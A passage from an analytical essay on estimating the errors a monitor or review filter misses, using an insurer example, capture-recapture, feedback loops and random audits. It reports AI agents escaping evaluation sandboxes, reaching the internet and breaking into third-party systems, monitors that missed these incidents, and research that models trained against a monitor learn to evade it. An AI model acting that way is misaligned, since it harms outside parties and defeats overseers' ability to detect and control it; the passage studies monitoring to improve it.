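| 0 | 1,014 | 14,800 |
| 0.05 | 1,150 | 13,000 |
| 0.18 | 1,520 | 9,900 |
| 0.27 | 1,770 | 8,500 |
| 0.35 | 2,000 | 7,500 |

So a fairly modest correlation is enough to halve the estimate.

The estimate can also be too high if the checks tend to catch different errors. Anthropic ran its three main incidents through the offline monitor and through auto mode, which checks each action before an agent carries it out. The offline monitor would have flagged the incidents involving Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model. Auto mode would have stopped Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but blocked only 7% of the internal model's actions. Each check therefore caught two incidents, with one caught by both, so the formula gives a total of four when there were three. Three cases are far too few for a real estimate, but auto mode would have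 caught an incident that the offline monitor missed.

The insurer's second check is still useful. The 1,000 errors that only the second check found prove that the filter misses some errors, and the total is at least 6,000 whatever the correlation. The 7,500 figure is less certain, and the insurer should say so when reporting it.

### OpenAI's employee reports

OpenAI compared its monitor's flags with employees' reports and found that the monitor had flagged every case the employees reported. This is a capture-recapture study with complete overlap. If the monitor finds 400 incidents and employees report 20 of those, the formula estimates a total of 400 × 20 ÷ 20 = 400 incidents, which means an estimated zero misses.

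That conclusion follows only if employees are as likely to notice an incident the monitor misses as one it catches. GovAI's objection that employees may catch only obvious misbehaviour applies to this assumption. The company in the example could have another 10,000 subtle incidents that neither employees nor the monitor can recognise, and the formula would still give 400.

The number of reports matters too. Even with independence, a monitor that caught 20 out of 20 reported incidents could still miss up to about 14% of incidents, while catching 300 out of 300 would lower that limit to 1%. I'd treat OpenAI's result as a check that the monitor isn't failing on easy cases. The comparison was worth making because even one missed report would have suggested a problem, but a perfect score is weak evidence about the hard cases.

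### AI models that miss the same things

Recent research suggests that an AI monitor and a second AI model are often far from independent, even when they come from different companies. This matters because another AI model is the obvious choice for a second detector.

The closest parallel to the insurer's problem is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which used several detectors to estimate how much of the web AI systems write. On 1.77 million pages written by people, two of the detectors shared 5,278 false alarms, about as many as the 5,422 expected if they were independent. But their misses on AI-written text were correlated, at 0.27 in one test set and 0.18 in another. The researchers acknowledge that this biases their estimate downwards. They left out another detector, from the same developer as one of the others, because it clearly broke the independence assumption.

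It would be easy to check only the false alarms, since those are what reviewers see, and wrongly conclude that two detectors are independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges who would be equally informative:

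Effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous sentences. But Kohli found that difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only a small part of the shortfall on this task. Human annotators also had more effective votes than the models, between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions.

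Different models also tend to make the same mistakes on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. Using better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

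Some evidence points the other way. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) reports correlations of only 0.05 to 0.25 among four code-checking agents, which together caught 76% of bugs. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. One review by that model and one by a different model together caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also could not verify some records of the same-model reviews.

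A second model is often worth running to find more errors, but its results are a poor basis for calculating how many remain. A check that uses different information is more promising. The insurer could compare payments with repair shops' invoices, which might expose errors that no model could find from the claim file alone.

### Anthropic's wider re-scan

An organisation that discovers a serious miss will want to search its old records for others. Anthropic did this in 2026, after OpenAI's sandbox escape.

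Anthropic began with about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and used an AI agent to search them. It announced three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

The list was incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, in which the model also had internet access. They scanned it and found a fourth incident: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems in January, months before the other incidents. The search missed this incident because it didn't cover the transcript, and nothing suggests it would have failed to detect the incident otherwise.

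Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations, training runs and the logs of sub-agents. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

This was a sensible way to look for something so rare. The four incidents involved seven runs, roughly one transcript in 70 million, so a random sample of 100,000 would almost certainly have contained none. The result is good evidence that the records don't contain many more incidents like the known ones.

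It doesn't prove there were no others. The initial scan cleared about 472 million transcripts, some of which could contain a harmful act that showed no sign of internet access. Claude could also have misjudged some of the 9.2 million, as the offline monitor did with Mythos 5. Anthropic's statement doesn't cover less severe cases or anything missing from the logs.

Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small test, similar to seeding four errors. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it designed the search. All four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble an incident that hasn't been found.

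It is easy to overlook what a clean result covers. In its August post on security, Anthropic said that monitors run over recent internal evaluations had found no model breaking out to reach external resources it was not supposed to. Those evaluations ran inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, whereas the four incidents happened in the outside partner's environments.

Anthropic could strengthen a future search by planting varied incidents in the records and counting how many remain after both stages. It has also agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period. Preparing material for an outsider had already exposed the gap in the first list.

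### Complaints and later outcomes

The insurer will hear about some of its missed errors from customers. Suppose 6,000 of the 9,800 missed errors are overpayments and the other 3,800 are underpayments or wrongful refusals. If a tenth of the customers who lost out complain within six months, and nobody complains about being overpaid, the insurer will uphold 380 complaints. It will then know that the filter missed at least 380 errors, but it can't calculate the total without knowing how many affected customers didn't complain.

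Complaints are useful mainly because they don't depend on the filter. A customer knows that the roof still leaks even if nothing in the claim file shows it. The insurer loses some of this advantage if an AI model with the same criteria for errors as the filter decides which complaints a person reviews.

Complaints are a bad way to calculate recall. The insurer corrects the errors its reviewers find, so those customers have little reason to complain, and nearly all upheld complaints concern claims the filter passed. Recall calculated from complaints would therefore be close to zero even for an excellent filter. Complaints are more useful for discovering kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant, and for spotting changes over time. To compare months fairly, the insurer should count only complaints made within a fixed period after each claim, such as 90 days, because recent claims have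 had less time to draw complaints.

Outsiders sometimes notice harm quickly, but this is of little use to an organisation if they can't tell whose system caused it. PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident from its own review in July.

Outside evidence can also show that a company's own account is incomplete. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, researchers said that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten websites that the company had not disclosed. Such reports are more likely to cover harms that leave a public trace, so they might never include an agent that quietly spoiled an internal experiment.

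| Substitute | What it measures | How it fails | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Recall for the kinds of error planted | Leaves out kinds nobody thought of; doesn't count real errors | Rare, severe harms that people can describe |
| Second detector | Errors that one check missed and the other found; the total, if the checks are independent | Gives too low a total when both miss the same kinds | Finding more errors, especially with different information |
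| Wider re-scan | Past cases that the new search can recognise | Misses unfamiliar cases and anything outside the records searched | Looking for more incidents like a known one |
| Complaints and later outcomes | A minimum number of misses | Arrive late; leave out harms that nobody notices or reports | Discovering new kinds of error |

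## When the filter learns from its own flags

So far, the insurer's filter and AI system have stayed the same from month to month. In practice, the insurer would probably use its reviewers' findings to retrain the filter on the claims people have read and to correct the AI system so that it repeats fewer of its errors. Both steps are sensible, but if people read only flagged claims, neither step uses any information about the errors that pass unread. The gap between the dashboard and the truth can therefore grow over time.

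### Retraining on reviewed cases

Before retraining the filter, the insurer has to decide what to do with the 980,000 claims nobody read. It could label them all as correct or leave them out.

Labelling the unflagged claims as correct would put 9,800 wrong claims into the training data as examples of correct ones, almost twice as many as the 5,000 labelled wrong. Of the 80,000 claims just below the threshold, 6% are wrong, but the training data would show no errors among them. The new filter would probably score such claims even lower.

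Chang and Wiens describe this danger in medicine, where researchers often count untested patients as healthy. Doctors test too few women for heart disease, so a model trained on their records may recommend fewer women for testing. If doctors followed its advice, the next set of records would contain even fewer diagnoses in women.

If the insurer leaves the unread claims out, the filter learns only to tell flagged claims apart. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a classifier that picks out the riskiest card payments. Investigators phone the cardholders and label each of these payments as genuine or fraudulent. Other labels arrive later, when cardholders dispute payments. If nobody disputes a payment within a set time, such as a month, the company counts it as genuine. A fraud that both the classifier and the cardholder missed therefore becomes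 a training example of a genuine payment.

The study used more than 75 million online payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent, and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. A classifier trained only on the investigators' labels put more real frauds among the day's alerts than one trained only on the delayed labels, which improved precision, the measure the company watches. But it was by far the worst at ranking all payments by risk, because retraining on flagged payments had left it poor at judging the rest.

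Training a separate classifier on each of the two kinds of label and averaging their scores worked better than pooling the labels. This makes good use of the late labels, though it relies on cardholders to notice the frauds that investigators never saw.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried a standard correction, which gives more weight to the kinds of payment that investigators seldom check. It made the alerts less precise because investigators mostly check the payments most likely to be fraudulent, so the correction gave those the least weight. The correction worked in a comparison where the training payments were chosen at random from all those above €500.

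### How a small difference runs away

The card data show a biased classifier, but not a bias that grows with each round of retraining. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show mathematically how that can happen. In their simplest model, one police officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn of coloured balls represents the crime records:

1. Put red balls in the urn for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to past recorded crime.
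2. Each day, draw a ball at random, put it back, and send the officer to that area.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.
4. Repeat. The share of black balls is the model's estimate of B's share of all crime.

The officer finds crime at each area's true rate, which is a generous assumption. Even so, if the two areas have equal crime rates, the model never learns this. With one ball of each colour at the start, the long-run share of black balls is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on chance in the early draws.

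Now suppose an officer who visits A finds a crime 10% of the time and one who visits B finds a crime 11% of the time. B should get 52.4% of the visits (11 out of 21). But the number of crimes found in B also depends on how often the officer goes there:

Chance that the next ball added is black = (black balls × 11%) ÷ (black balls × 11% + red balls × 10%)

When half the balls are black, this chance is 52.4%, which is right. When 60% are black, it is 62.3%, and when 90% are black, it is 90.8%. The new balls always include a higher share of black than the urn already has, so the urn's share keeps rising, and in the long run the officer goes only to B.

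Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with data from Oakland, California. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. The first area should have received 61% of the patrols, but in the simulation it eventually received all of them.

Residents' crime reports reduce the problem, because residents can report a crime no matter where the officer is. If reports and the officer's own finds count equally in the 10% and 11% example, the formula in the paper gives B 53.6% of the visits, close to the correct share. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. Customers' complaints could similarly reduce the problem in the insurer's filter, but only for the errors that customers report.

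The proposed fix is to leave some of the crimes that officers find out of the training data. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the police discard 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. If crime rates are equal, both areas then contribute equally to the data. In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each find and adding a new one only if the second ball is the other colour. Ensign and colleagues note that this is a variant of Horvitz-Thompson weighting. In their simulations, the urn settled close to the true shares. The fix also worked on PredPol, a commercial program for directing patrols, though its predictions remained noisy.

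These results all come from a model and simulations, so they don't show how fast a real police force's records would drift. Like other corrections for selective labels, the fix works only if every area has some chance of a visit. It therefore wouldn't work on the insurer's unflagged claims, which nobody reviews.

### Correcting only the flagged errors

The bias can also grow when the filter never changes. Suppose the insurer's engineers use the flagged errors to correct the AI system each quarter, halving the number of flagged errors each time. The unflagged errors have different causes that nobody has looked into, so they stay at 9,800 a month.

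| | Flagged errors | Unflagged errors | Actual errors | Error rate on the dashboard | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5,000 | 9,800 | 14,800 | 0.5% | 34% |
| After one correction | 2,500 | 9,800 | 12,300 | 0.25% | 20% |
| After two corrections | 1,250 | 9,800 | 11,050 | 0.125% | 11% |

Actual errors have fallen by 25%, which means 3,750 fewer claims go wrong each month, but the dashboard makes the improvement look much bigger because reported errors have fallen by 75%. The filter also catches a smaller share of errors than before, because the AI system now makes fewer of the kind the filter can recognise.

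The outcome could be better than this if the unflagged errors had the same causes as the flagged ones. The corrections would then reduce both by 75%, and recall would stay at 34%. But the corrections might only change the form of the errors, so that the AI system still gets the same claims wrong in ways the filter doesn't recognise. In that case, the 3,750 errors that the filter used to flag would go unflagged, the total would stay at 14,800, and recall would drop to 8%. The dashboard would show 0.125% in all three cases.

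The unlucky case is especially concerning when developers train an AI model on a monitor's verdicts. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) and other research found that language models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it.

Success on the dashboard may also lead the insurer to review less. If the filter still raises 15,000 false alarms a month after the two corrections, its precision falls from 25% to 7.7%, and the cost of finding an error rises from $40 to $130. Each error found still saves $500, far more than it costs to find, but a manager who sees few errors and many false alarms may want to raise the threshold.

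### Reserving part of the budget for chance

The insurer can fix both loops by having people review some claims chosen at random. It can then retrain the filter on errors the filter missed, using the weights from the random audit, and correct the AI system's unflagged errors. It should test each new filter on audited claims left out of training. A fresh random sample each month would also show whether actual errors are falling as fast as reported ones.

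Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, studied how to divide a budget this way at the IRS, which needs its audits both to recover unpaid tax and to estimate how much tax people underreport in total. The IRS has traditionally used targeted audits for the recovery and random audits, about 15,000 a year, for the estimate.

They tested several ways of combining the two on past random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose true results were known. Each year an algorithm could choose 600 returns from about 11,000. It learned the results after a delay and used them to improve later choices. The first two years' choices were entirely random, so every algorithm started with some unbiased data.

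Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. Predict how much tax each return underreports.
2. Audit the returns with the highest predictions. In the versions reported here, these take up 80% of the budget.
3. Sort the remaining returns into groups with similar predictions.
4. For each remaining audit, draw a group at random, favouring the riskier groups but giving each one a minimum chance. Then draw a return from that group, with equal chances.
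5. Estimate the total using Horvitz-Thompson weights for the randomly drawn returns. The returns audited in step 2 count once each.

The next table shows the main results. Bias is how far, on average, the estimate of mean underreporting was from the true value. Total error also includes random variation.

| Way of choosing the audits | Revenue found | Bias | Total error | Audits that found under $200 |
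|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, estimate from a model using all audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate from the random part only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 40.8% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less noisy version | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

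Adaptive Bin Sampling gave up 7% of the revenue and removed nearly all the bias. But its estimates were so noisy that their total error was larger than that of the purely targeted method. In any one year, the targeted method's biased estimate would typically have been closer to the true value.

I'd still prefer the unbiased estimate for most purposes, because averaging over several years reduces noise but not bias. If the errors in different years were independent, averaging nine yearly estimates would cut the noise from about 25% to 8%, while the targeted method would still be off by 16%. An organisation that needs a good figure each year and can tolerate some bias might prefer the model that used all the audits, including the random 10%, because it had the smallest total error of any method in the table. Henderson and colleagues consider such estimates unacceptable for many public agencies,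 because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small.

The test also shows that learning from targeted audits can be useful. Algorithms that learned from all their audits found between $1.3 million and $6.2 million more than those that learned only from the random ones. At the time, the IRS trained one of its main risk models only on random audits. This avoids the retraining loop but, on this evidence, discards useful information.

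The purely targeted method found the most revenue, so the random audits did not pay for themselves by improving later choices. Henderson and colleagues think changes in the returns and mistakes in the predictions led the targeted method to try a wide variety of cases anyway, and they warn that this may not happen in a larger population. The targeted method also started with two years of random audits to learn from, which a filter trained only on its own flags does not have.

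### How large the reserve should be

A larger random share makes the estimate steadier but reduces revenue. In the tax test, raising the share from 10% to 20% cut revenue from $41.3 million to $38.7 million and noise in the estimate from 37% to 30%. Raising it to 40% cut revenue to $33.1 million and noise to 21%.

These percentages don't apply directly to the insurer, because precision depends mainly on the number of random cases. A tenth of 600 audits is 60, while a twentieth of the insurer's 20,000 reviews is 1,000. Suppose the insurer takes its reserve from the lower-scoring half of the flags, where 10% of claims are wrong.

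| Claims in the reserve | Share of reviews | Flagged errors given up | Errors found at random | Range for errors among the 980,000 unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 100 | 10 | 4,700 to 17,900 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 400 | 40 | 7,000 to 13,300 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 8,000 to 11,900 |

I'd start with a reserve of 1,000 and combine several months' results, because larger reserves miss many more errors for a modest gain in precision. A rule borrowed from elsewhere could set the wrong size. For example, US government guidance from 2018 asked agencies to estimate their rates of improper payment to within 3 percentage points, a margin that would be useless for an unflagged error rate of 1%.

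Every random review takes time that someone could have spent checking a more likely error. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues think fraud investigators would ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, and they have a point. If investigators spent 5 of their 100 daily checks on random payments, they would check about 1,800 a year and find perhaps four frauds, too few to teach a classifier much. Disputes from cardholders are a better source of missed frauds, though they leave out any that cardholders overlook.

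The insurer's errors are more common, and it can avoid most of the cost of random review by paying for extra reviews. If it replaced 1,000 flagged claims with random ones, it would find 90 fewer errors, a loss of $45,000 at $500 each. Keeping all the flagged claims and reading 1,000 more at random would cost $10,000 and find about 10 errors worth $5,000, for a net cost of $5,000 a month.

Random checks can also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the tax test, over half of the purely random audits found less than $200, compared with 38% under Adaptive Bin Sampling. But people may stop complying if they know nobody will ever check them, and giving every return some chance of an audit removes that certainty. Henderson and colleagues left deterrence out of their test, and they describe the evidence on whether audits deter evasion as mixed.

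As the AI system improves on flagged errors, keeping the reserve means missing fewer of them. After the two corrections, if the remaining flagged errors are spread across the scores as before, about 2.7% of the lower-scoring flags are wrong. Leaving 1,000 of those flags unreviewed would then miss about 27 errors instead of 100, while the random audit would still find about 10.
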